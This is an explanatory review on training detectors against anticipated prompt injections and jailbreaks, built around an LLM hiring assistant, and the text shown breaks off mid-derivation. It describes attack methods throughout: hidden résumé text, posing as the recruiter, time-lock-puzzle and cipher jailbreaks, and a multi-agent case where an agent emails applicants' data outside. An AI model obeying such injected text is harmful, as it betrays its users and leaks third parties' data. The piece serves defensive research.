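# Training detectors on anticipated attacks to protect LLM applications from new prompt injections and jailbreaks

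## Prompt attacks and the detectors that guard LLM applications

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting which words come next. An LLM application is software that passes text from users, documents or tools to an LLM and uses the output, sometimes to take actions. A prompt attack is text written to make an LLM application do something its developer or user does not want. The main kinds are jailbreaks, which are meant to produce output that the model should refuse to give, and prompt injections, which are meant to override the application's instructions.

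Many developers guard their applications with a detector, which is separate from the LLM and labels text as an attack or as benign. Most detectors learn from past attacks and tend to miss new kinds. One proposed remedy is to also train them on anticipated attacks, which are attacks that defenders expect and write or generate themselves before seeing anyone use them.

### One application, from input to action

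A company might use an LLM assistant for hiring. Its developer has given it standing instructions to score each résumé against the job description, answer the recruiter's questions, and email promising candidates to arrange interviews. The model's input includes text from the developer and the recruiter, as well as résumés, candidates' emails, and any portfolio pages the assistant opens, all of which are written by strangers. The assistant produces scores and summaries for the recruiter and sends emails in the company's name.

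An LLM résumé screener reads a document supplied by the person it assesses, as Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield*, and some applicants exploit this. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a purpose-built detector over 196,682 real résumés from the hiring platform hireEZ. It flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text that seemed intended to sway automated screening, such as white letters on a white page or type too small to see. More than 90% of these hidden passages were lists of skills or invented experience, with no instructions. This trick predates LLM screening and also works on keyword search.

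Estimates of how common this is vary. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Hidden text can include watermark fragments and decorative template text as well as attempted manipulation, which probably explains part of the difference between estimates.

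A hidden instruction can do more damage if the assistant can send email. Beyond changing a score, it can cause a data breach by making the assistant forward other candidates' files to an outside address. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, said in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) that once models can use tools, a successful injection can set off a chain of real actions.

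### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes how most LLM applications join the developer's instructions and the outside text into one string. The software then splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the next token from all the previous ones. A sentence in a résumé enters that computation the same way as a sentence from the developer.

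Older systems had a similar problem and largely fixed it. Telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could command the switch by whistling. The phone company solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Databases use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never runs a user's input as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned developers not to expect a similar fix for LLMs. Its technical director David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no separate categories of instruction and data for a fix to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

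Developers mark the parts of the string with special tags that show whether each stretch of text comes from the system, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give these sources different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well the model internally represents these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probe to a conversation in which some text was in the style of a model's own reasoning, and found that the style affected the result more than the tag did. With correct tags, the probe gave that text an 85% probability of being reasoning. When they retagged the whole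 conversation as user text, that probability was still 85%, and the probability of "user" was 2%.

The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe detected the least confusion about the source to 70% where it detected the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and enforce no separation between them. The proof leaves open how rare successful attacks can become, which is the question that matters for a detector.

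### Jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections

The kinds of prompt attack differ in who attacks and who gets hurt, and so in what the application ought to do.

| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | The user | Someone else, who writes material that the model reads |
| Example in the hiring assistant | A recruiter disguises a request for malware as an interview exercise | A recruiter orders the assistant to reveal its confidential scoring rules | An applicant hides an order to rank their résumé first |
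| Who is harmed | Mostly people outside the application | The developer or the company that runs it | The user, and others who depend on the result |
| Good response | Refuse | Keep to the developer's instructions | Complete the user's task with the document, and do not follow the hidden order |

Papers define prompt injection and jailbreaks differently. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, separate direct from indirect injection by delivery route, as the table does. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies, define jailbreaks broadly to include attempts to break the order of authority between instructions, which covers much of what others call injection. Jacob and colleagues keep the two apart and suspect that detectors that mix them up raise more false alarms.

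A sentence hidden in one applicant's résumé can harm both the employer and better-qualified applicants. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten synthetic résumés. When all ten applicants were equally qualified, adding one sentence of self-praise raised a résumé by about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and by less than one with GPT-4o-mini. In mixed pools, a sentence ordering the model to prefer the candidate raised weaker applicants by 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage faded as more applicants tried it. The experiments were small and used one job description, and neither model is among today's strongest, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

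Refusal is a sufficient response to a jailbreak, but it is a poor response to an indirect injection in a résumé, because the recruiter still needs the résumé read. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difference. In one task, the model must list every university mentioned in a text, into which the researchers have inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the inserted text. A model that includes Stanford in its list has correctly treated the insertion as data. A model that leaves Stanford out has ignored part of the document, but ordinary attack tests score it the same as one that includes Stanford.

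None of the 48 configurations they tested did well on both counts. Llama 3.3 70B avoided ignoring the insertion in 96.5% of cases but avoided obeying it in only 47.8%. With a defence called SecAlign, the same model avoided obeying it in 99.3% of cases, but its score for not ignoring it fell to 71.0%. SecAlign and the other defences in that study harden the model itself, so these numbers do not measure detectors. Using a detector still involves a cruder version of the same trade-off, because blocking a flagged résumé outright loses the whole document. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports a caution from the hireEZ researchers that applicants may have unknowingly used templates containing hidden text.

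### How a detector works

Most detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects examples, labels each one as attack or benign, and trains a model to score attacks high and benign examples low. Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM with 8 billion parameters on about 20,000 examples, half of them attacks. The benign half included both ordinary chatbot questions and text from applications, so that the detector would learn not to flag either.

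For a new input *x*, the trained detector produces a score *s(x)*, usually between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold *t*, and the detector flags the input if *s(x)* ≥ *t*. What happens next is a separate decision. The application can block the input, cut out the suspicious passage, or hold the document for a person to look at. It could also let the assistant read the résumé but withhold its power to send email. (What a detector for this assistant should read, and when, is a design problem of its own.)

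Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Jacob and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, on their own benchmark. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 22.8% of the attacks and 2.9% of the benign inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 reduced false alarms to 1.0% and detection to 12.8%. Their own detector performed better but still had this tradeoff. It flagged 94.8% of attacks when they allowed 1% false alarms, 65.3% at 0.1%, and 47.5% at 0.05%. They acknowledge that they mistakenly chose those thresholds on the test data, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

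### Detection rate, false alarm rate and attack success rate

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 real résumés, of which 100 contained hidden manipulation and 9,900 did not. They published other measures (precision and recall), from which these counts follow:

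| Detector | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Attacks missed | Benign résumés flagged (of 9,900) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5 | 95 | 6 | 5% | 0.06% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 93 | 5 | 7% | 0.05% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | 13 | about 9,600 | 87% | about 97% |

The last row is approximate because the published figures are rounded; the true false alarm rate is between 93% and 99%. DataSentinel's detection rate, though it would look respectable on its own, is worthless with so many false alarms, since a rule that flagged every résumé would do about as well. The other two detectors rarely flag honest applicants but miss nearly all the dishonest ones. Judging a detector therefore requires both rates. Because attacks are rare, even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

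The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and it measures something else again. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) draws the distinction: an injection can be present in the input without the model following it. Suppose that 100 applicants hide instructions, the detector blocks 80 of those résumés, and the model follows the hidden text in 5 of the remaining 20. The detection rate is 80% and the attack success rate is 5%. In general, if flagged inputs are always blocked,

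attack success rate = (1 − detection rate) × (share of unflagged attacks that work on the model).

So a low attack success rate may be due mostly to the model, with the detector contributing little. The rate also depends on how success is defined. Barach counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changes, which is stricter than counting any odd output. Hong and colleagues found that measured success depends on the target model, the settings and the automated judge, and that a low rate sometimes means only that the model failed to carry out a garbled request. The hireEZ study has no attack success rate because its researchers chose, for ethical reasons, not to test whether the hidden text had changed any hiring outcomes.

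### Why a classifier is reliable only near its examples

Training determines a classifier's scores on inputs like its training examples. On other inputs, the scores depend on how the classifier happens to extrapolate. Many different decision boundaries would separate the training attacks from the benign texts but classify unfamiliar inputs differently. If every attack in the training set contains a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions, a classifier can do very well by learning to spot such commands. It will then give a low score to an attack without one, such as a hidden list of skills.

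Something close to that happened on the résumés. Zhang and colleagues say PromptGuard and PromptArmor did poorly because they focus on explicit instructions, which most of the hidden passages lacked. As plain text, a hidden skill list looks just like a visible one. The detectors that worked compared what a person would see on the page with what the software extracted from the file. The test somewhat favoured these detectors, because the researchers drew the 100 malicious résumés from cases that their own detectors had flagged. PromptGuard's results on other tests fit the same pattern. Its makers reported a detection rate of 71% at 1% false alarms on their own tests, while Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8% on theirs.

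Inputs that differ from the training data cause false alarms as well as misses. When Jacob and colleagues removed chatbot conversations from the training set, their detector wrongly flagged far more of the harmless conversations in the test. The test used different source texts and linking phrases from the training set, but largely the same attack strategies. Their high detection rate is therefore good evidence that a detector can cope with new wording, but little evidence of how it would handle new strategies.

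The inputs to any classifier change over time. As résumé styles shift and new job titles appear, a detector trained on last year's files slowly gets worse. This drift isn't aimed at the detector's weak spots, so a developer can sample recent inputs, measure the decline and retrain. An attacker, however, searches for those weak spots. If a detector flags 99% of the possible phrasings of a hidden instruction and applicants choose phrasings at random, 1% will get through. But an attacker who can test phrasings will find one that passes after about 100 random tries on average, and can then reuse it every time. The same detector's detection rate against that attacker is then zero.

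A single job applicant can rarely run such tests because the employer does not show them the score, but they can borrow from others. Kingery reports that online videos and free templates already teach people how to hide prompts in résumés. Defenders cannot list every phrasing of an attack because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to reword one. The inseparability proof similarly shows that finite training cannot guarantee the same treatment for every text with the same meaning. A detector without that guarantee may still stop most of the attacks it encounters.

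How many attacks a classifier stops depends heavily on which examples it was trained on, and real examples are scarce. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk on building such a classifier, reports that developers have almost no labelled attacks to train on at the start and get new ones only rarely and unpredictably after release.

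## The case for training a detector before the attack appears

The argument for training detectors on anticipated attacks has six premises:

1. New prompt attacks will keep appearing, and models alone will not resist all of them.
2. Waiting for real examples leaves a period in which attackers do harm.
3. Attackers' goals, means and habits make much of what they will try predictable.
4. Defenders can produce realistic examples of it.
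5. A detector trained on these examples will flag real attacks at a tolerable false alarm rate.
6. The benefit will survive once attackers adapt.

If premise 1 or 2 is false, there is little reason to hurry. Premises 3 to 5 concern whether such a detector can work at all, and premise 6 concerns how long it would keep working.

### Is there a reason to act early?

Premise 1 would fail if models became so good at ignoring injected orders and refusing harmful requests that a detector had nothing left to catch. There are some signs of this. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 injected tasks on each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that the GPT-5.5 result may only reflect which attacks the benchmark contains, and point to a large public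 competition in which some attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

A small test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supports this caution. A recent model resisted all the existing attack cases that the researchers selected, but 17.5% of the new cases they generated succeeded. Larger models are not always safer. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) found in *CapLite* that the larger models in two open-weight families followed injected instructions more often. The best evidence on premise 1 would be how often new attacks by people who know the model succeed against the newest models without a detector.

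Premise 2 holds only if attackers do real damage between the first use of an attack and the defenders' response. In ordinary software this period can be long. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched download records from 11 million computers for files that exploited a software flaw before its public disclosure. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

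The same data also supports an objection to training in advance. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of those computers, and after disclosure the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. If prompt attacks follow this pattern, most of the harm comes from attackers copying known attacks, and a quick response to the first sighting (the approach of Cisco's protection platform) could prevent most of it without any prediction. That response would come too late for the first victims, who may be the ones the attacker most wanted to reach. To choose between the two approaches, defenders need records of when people first used each prompt attack, when anyone noticed, and how much harm it did in between.

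### Can defenders guess what attackers will do?

New attacks are likely to be somewhat predictable. An applicant who attacks the hiring assistant wants a higher score or an interview, can reach the model only through documents it reads, and may well copy a template from the internet. Attackers of ordinary software also reuse what works, which Bilge and Dumitras think is the most likely reason attacks surge after a vulnerability is disclosed.

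Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, give the main reason for doubt, which is that any text could be an attack on an LLM. Research on fooling image classifiers, by contrast, mostly assumed that the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, so defenders knew the range of attacks they had to withstand. Many successful attacks on LLMs use invented personas, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to search for automatically.

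Premise 3 can still be true despite this objection, because it requires only that much of what attackers try is predictable. But goals are easier to predict than strategies. A defender could foresee that applicants will try to raise their scores and still have no idea how. Comparing the predictions that defenders wrote down by a certain date with the attacks that people used after it would show whether premise 3 is true.

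Premise 4 requires realistic examples, which should read like something an attacker would write, appear in the kind of document the application handles, and work on the model. It is easy to get this wrong. Most of the hidden text in the résumés from hireEZ gave no instructions, so a defender who had imagined only hidden commands would have trained on the wrong kind of example.

Rando and colleagues add that automated search tends to produce gibberish, and that people still beat it at finding the worst attacks. That comparison is from 2025 and needs to be repeated with current models. Their point about how attacks are scored may hold for longer. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", so researchers ask an LLM to judge whether an attack worked, and many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A training set that relied on such a judge would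 include many attacks that do nothing. A fair test of premise 4 would be to train one detector on generated attacks and another on real ones, then compare them on real attacks from a later period.

### Would the detector work, and for how long?

Premise 5 needs the detector to learn what makes its training examples attacks, and not the quirks of whoever or whatever wrote them. It also needs benign text to look different enough. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the application. Suppose *N* attacks and *B* benign inputs arrive, and the extra training raises the detection rate from *d*₀ to *d*₁ and the false alarm rate from *f*₀ to *f*₁. If a missed attack costs *h* on average and a false alarm costs *c*, the training is worthwhile when

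*N*(*d*₁ − *d*₀)*h* > *B*(*f*₁ − *f*₀)*c*.

If 100 of 10,000 résumés contain attacks, about the proportion in the hireEZ data, then raising the detection rate by 20 percentage points and the false alarm rate by one catches 20 more attacks and flags 99 more honest applicants. This is a gain only if a missed attack does at least about five times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true if flagged résumés go to a recruiter, but it is harder to defend if flagged applicants are rejected.

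The most serious practical objection is that the detector may learn to treat the vocabulary of attacks as a sign of malicious intent. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this can happen when a classifier is trained only on injection text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that trained classifiers often flag legitimate questions about prompt attacks. Adding thousands of anticipated attacks without similar benign texts could make this worse. The hiring assistant's detector might then flag any security engineer who mentions prompt injection as a speciality.

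There is also an objection in principle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient prompt filter can exist, assuming that secure time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and then obeys the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

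Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real exploits. Premise 5 doesn't require a filter that catches everything, so the theorem doesn't refute it. A milder version of the problem is already common. Hong and colleagues list ciphers and other encodings among the known jailbreak techniques, and these work because the model can decode text that a surface-level filter cannot. Deciding premise 5 would require the detection rate on real attacks that appeared after the detector was trained, at a false alarm rate measured on the application's own traffic.

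Premise 6 draws the strongest criticism. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) adds that systems that stopped only 99% of database injections would soon be "hacked to pieces".

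The value of the extra training depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If training cuts the share of attack phrasings that get past the detector from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker guessing at random needs about 1,000 tries on average instead of 100. That is an obstacle if the application limits attempts or hides its verdicts, but not if the attacker can practise on a copy of the detector. Researchers who adapted their attacks to published detectors have defeated many of them. Settling premise 6 would require measuring how much more time, skill and access attackers need after the extra training.

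### Known attacks, abnormal inputs and anticipated attacks

Training on anticipated attacks is an alternative to two older ways of detecting attacks. Signature detection compares an input with known attacks, while anomaly detection models normal use and flags anything that deviates from it.

| | Signature detection | Anomaly detection | Training on anticipated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | Examples of the attack | A good record of normal use | Good guesses about future attacks |
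| What it misses | First uses and rewordings | Attacks that look normal | Strategies that nobody guessed |
| Typical false alarm | A document that quotes a known attack | An honest but unusual input | Honest text that resembles the guesses |

Signatures are fast and precise on known wordings, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* notes that an attacker can evade them by substituting synonyms. A classifier trained on past attacks handles rewording better. Anticipatory training typically uses the same kind of classifier and changes only the training data.

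Anomaly detection is attractive because it needs no examples of attacks. The detector measures how far an input lies from the normal inputs it has seen. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) lists prompt injection detectors of this type, which compare numerical representations of texts.

Most legitimate programs run on many computers, so rarity is a useful warning sign for software, and Bilge and Dumitras recommend scoring files by how common they are. But every résumé is unique, and a new profession or an unusual career would look as abnormal to an anomaly detector as an attack. The detector would also miss a hidden list of skills unless it also examined how the page looks. A defender who had anticipated hidden skill lists could train a detector on them directly, but one who hadn't might do no better than the anomaly detector. The two methods miss different attacks, so combining them can help, although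 their false alarms also add up.

### What malware and spam detection suggest

Antivirus companies faced a similar choice. Analysts could write a signature only after studying malware that had got through, so the companies added methods that looked for suspicious features or behaviour. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) measured how well these methods worked. The testers froze 13 products on 7 March 2014, disconnected them from the internet, and exposed them to 1,200 pieces of malware that first appeared shortly afterwards.

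The products' protection rates ranged from 57% to 98%. The better products did not raise more false alarms. The one at 98% raised three, while the one at 57% raised sixteen. So a detector can stop a lot of malware that nobody had seen when its makers last updated it. But the test compared finished products, not ways of building them, so it is no evidence that the products stopped new malware because their makers had anticipated it.

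Howard, Pfeffer and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Signatures of Future Malware Variants*, came closer to testing anticipation. They used deep learning to find patterns in how malware families had developed, predicted each family's next variants, and added the predictions to a detector. The new detector caught 11 new variants that the original missed, with no extra false positives. The predictions came up to five months before the attacks. Eleven is a small number, and new variants of known families are probably easier to predict than a new kind of attack.

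Malware also seems to change slowly, which makes it easier to predict. Harang and Ducau (2018), in *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, collected 3 million files a month for 16 months, trained a model on each month's files, and measured its confidence on files from later months. The share of files on which a model had very low confidence rose by only about one percentage point per quarter, which they interpret as the rate at which new malware appeared. However, this measure counts a malicious file as familiar if the model confidently labels it benign, so it would miss the most successful evasions.

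Training on attacks made to defeat the detector has also worked for malware, within limits. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that earlier researchers cut attack success from 90% to 5% in controlled settings this way, at 8 to 12 times the usual training time. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tried two different attacks on one detector. The first uses full knowledge of the detector to alter the numbers it computes from a file, and the second rewrites the program without changing what it does. Training against each attack reduced its success, from 100% to as little as 3.2% for the first and from 13% to 5.1% for the second, but neither kind of training protected against the other attack. Prompt detectors may have the same weakness, since a large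 training set may still cover only a few attack strategies.

Spam filtering seems a closer match, because a spam filter also reads free text from strangers. Spammers' ability to adapt was already being discussed in 2004, when John Graham-Cumming gave a conference talk called "How to beat an adaptive spam filter", which Rando and colleagues cite. But spam has to make sense to the person it is meant to persuade, which limits how far the sender can disguise it, whereas a prompt injection has to affect only a model and may be invisible to people.

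The comparison with malware fails in several other ways. A malicious program must still work after its author disguises it, which rules out most changes, whereas an attacker can reword a prompt almost without limit. A program that steals passwords is also malicious on nearly any computer, but "rank this candidate first" is an attack in a résumé and a legitimate instruction from the recruiter. Software companies can permanently stop an attack by patching the flaw, but nobody has a patch for prompt injection. Antivirus researchers also have millions of samples to learn from, while developers of prompt-attack detectors start with almost none. This shortage makes anticipated attacks more valuable but also harder to check against real ones.

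### Limiting what a successful injection can do

Some security researchers expect some injections to succeed, so they would rather put effort into building applications that limit the damage than into training detectors. Meta's "Rule of Two" is a rule of thumb that, without human approval, an agent should have at most two of three things in a session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The hiring assistant has all three. Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because attacks have worked with only two present.

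A stricter approach is to limit by design what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to find Ana's email address in her résumé and invite her to an interview. CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

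1. A "privileged" model, which sees the recruiter's request but never the résumé, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the résumé, extracts the address and sends the invitation.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the résumé and returns the address.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy. It might allow trusted recipients and ask the recruiter about any others.

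An instruction hidden in the résumé cannot add a step to the program, such as forwarding other candidates' files. It could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, a weakness of Willison's earlier two-model design. The policy check is meant to catch this.

The guarantee covers actions, but much of the hiring assistant's work is judgement. A hidden list of skills can still raise the score a quarantined model gives a résumé. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that untrusted data can also determine which branch of the program runs. If the program invites everyone who scores above eight, a manipulated score leads to an invitation without breaking any rule. Because most candidates' addresses come from their own résumés, the policies would also require the recruiter to approve nearly every email, and the recruiter might soon do so without looking. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue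 and the upkeep of policies as limitations.

CaMeL also makes agents less capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points across the two strongest. Most failures happened because the privileged model has to write the whole program before seeing any data and cannot add a step when the data requires one. On a separate set of tasks, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

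CaMeL has larger drawbacks for weaker models. Xu and colleagues tested it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the models completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without CaMeL, and used more than three times as many tokens. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of cases. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a stronger model, also needed more tokens with CaMeL, about 2.8 times as many for the median task.

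*The Devil is in the Context* compares CaMeL with detectors on its newly generated attacks. CaMeL let 2.5% of the attacks succeed and had a task success rate of 27.5%, while the detector PromptArmor let 7.5% succeed and had a task success rate of 90%. The published percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be only two attacks. PromptArmor also did badly on the hireEZ résumés, so its result here may not carry over to other applications.

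CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Their fix passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It stopped all the attacks in their tests but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

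This approach offers little protection against jailbreaks. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*), but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If a recruiter tricks the assistant into writing malware as an "interview exercise", the harm is in the answer itself, and there is no tool call for a policy to block.

Injections that only alter the text of an answer have the same advantage. Xu and colleagues designed CapLite so that an agent can message only recipients the user has named, and no attack on its actions succeeded in 13,935 attempts. That count excludes 20 of the benchmark's 949 attack cases per model because they aimed only to put a sentence in the final answer, which CapLite does not defend against. To cover such gaps, Tallam and Miller propose extending CaMeL to screen incoming prompts and audit outputs, and a detector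 could do both.

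## What counts as a novel attack

An attack is novel to a detector if it differs from the detector's training examples, and the difference can be small or large. Hidden lists of skills, for example, are an old trick, but they were new to detectors trained to detect explicit commands.

Suppose the training set for the hiring assistant's detector includes a hidden English note at the foot of a résumé. The note poses as the recruiter and asks for a top score. The next attack could differ from it in several ways:

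| Degree of novelty | What the next applicant does |
|---|---|
| New wording | Makes the same false claim and the same request in other words |
| New target task | Poses as the recruiter again, but asks the assistant to leave an employment gap out of its summary |
| New carrier or language | Puts the note in a picture caption on a portfolio page, or writes it in Portuguese |
| New combination of known strategies | Poses as the recruiter and also pretends that the scoring is already over, when the training set has examples of each trick but none of both together |
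| New strategy | Claims no authority and gives no order, but gets a better score in a way that no training example uses |

Attacks lower in the table are generally harder to detect. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found that a classifier was less likely to catch jailbreaks whose strategies differed more from the others. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors got substantially worse as attacks changed over time. The order isn't strict, though, because a detector trained only on English might miss a simple translation and still catch a new combination.

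The boundaries are also debatable. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections only by construction, meaning how the attacker builds the text to make the model comply. An attack therefore stays in the same class if it asks for something new or reaches the model in a new way. Translating it into another language does change its class, because the paper counts translation as a form of obfuscation that can get text past a filter.

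Whether a strategy counts as new depends on how finely one divides strategies. Damianakis and Psounis divide attacks into six broad classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. They would add a seventh class only for attacks that work through a mechanism outside the existing six, do not fit as a technique within any of them, appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and call for a different kind of defence. They checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes, and none needed a seventh class. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any injection that fits nowhere else goes by default into one of the six classes, manipulation of the instruction itself.

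### Why shared words are a poor guide

Two attacks can work the same way without sharing any words. One applicant might hide a note in a résumé, written in English, in which they pose as the recruiter and ask for a top score. Another might write in Portuguese, pose as the head of personnel and ask the assistant to skip the reference check. Both rely on false authority, but they would look unrelated if judged by the number of words they share. A security engineer's résumé that quotes an attack as an example is harmless, even though it contains nearly all of the attack's words.

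Researchers often compare texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This method is of limited use for comparing attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that the similarity between whole attacks mostly reflects task details, such as email addresses and account numbers. One text can also combine several strategies, which a single similarity score cannot separate.

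Damianakis and Psounis measured how much embeddings reflect the way an attack is built. They took 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, removed the specific requests, and sorted the embeddings into ten clusters. With their best embedding model, which was instructed to represent how a text was built, two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 98% of the time if they used the same techniques and 39% of the time if they used different ones. But templates from different benchmarks that used the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time. Random pairs did so 15% of the time, presumably because many of them come from the same benchmark. The clusters therefore partly reflect each benchmark's writing style.

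A developer could train a detector on thousands of attacks that look diverse but use only a few strategies. They could also remove near-duplicates of the training data from a test set and wrongly conclude that the remaining attacks use new strategies. Attackers can take advantage of this by rewording known attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, rewrote the jailbreaks they collected from public sources because they expected AI companies to have blocked the exact published texts. In their view, a published jailbreak's mechanism is the part that carries over.

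### The Adversarial Déjà Vu hypothesis

If strategies matter more than wording, defenders need to know how often attackers invent new ones. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier attacks. For example, two separately published attack methods, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, both use the skill of presenting a harmful request as academic research.

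If the hypothesis is right, defenders have a much easier job, because they might be able to list most of the skills and generate combinations of them, even though they could never list every future attack.

The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* describes the test:

1. The researchers gathered jailbreaks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024.
2. An automated pipeline took harmful requests together with their jailbreak versions and described the skills involved. This produced 16,901 skills.
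3. The researchers split the attacks at 15 August 2024. They used the earlier attacks to build a dictionary and kept the later ones for testing.
4. They compressed the skills into about 397 "primitives", and a language model wrote a readable description of each.
5. They tested whether a few of these primitives could explain each skill in the later attacks.

### How the dictionary works

The compression uses sparse dictionary learning, a method from signal processing. It searches for a small set of building blocks that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate each item in a large collection.

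He and colleagues adapted the method to prompt injections and give the mathematics in full. For each strategy in an attack, a language model explains how the text diverts the target model, without mentioning the particular task. An embedding model then turns each explanation into a vector of length 1. The method compares these descriptions of strategies instead of the attacks' wording, which removes much of the distracting detail.

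The next step is to find the matrices *D* and *Γ* that minimise

½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁, where each column of *D* has length at most 1.

- *X* contains the *N* explanations, one vector per column.
- *D* is the dictionary. It has *K* columns, each representing a primitive, and *K* is much smaller than *N*.
- *Γ* contains the recipes. Each column gives the amount of every primitive in one explanation, so *DΓ* is the attempt to rebuild *X* from the primitives.
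- ‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² is the sum of the squared errors in that attempt. The ½ only simplifies the algebra.
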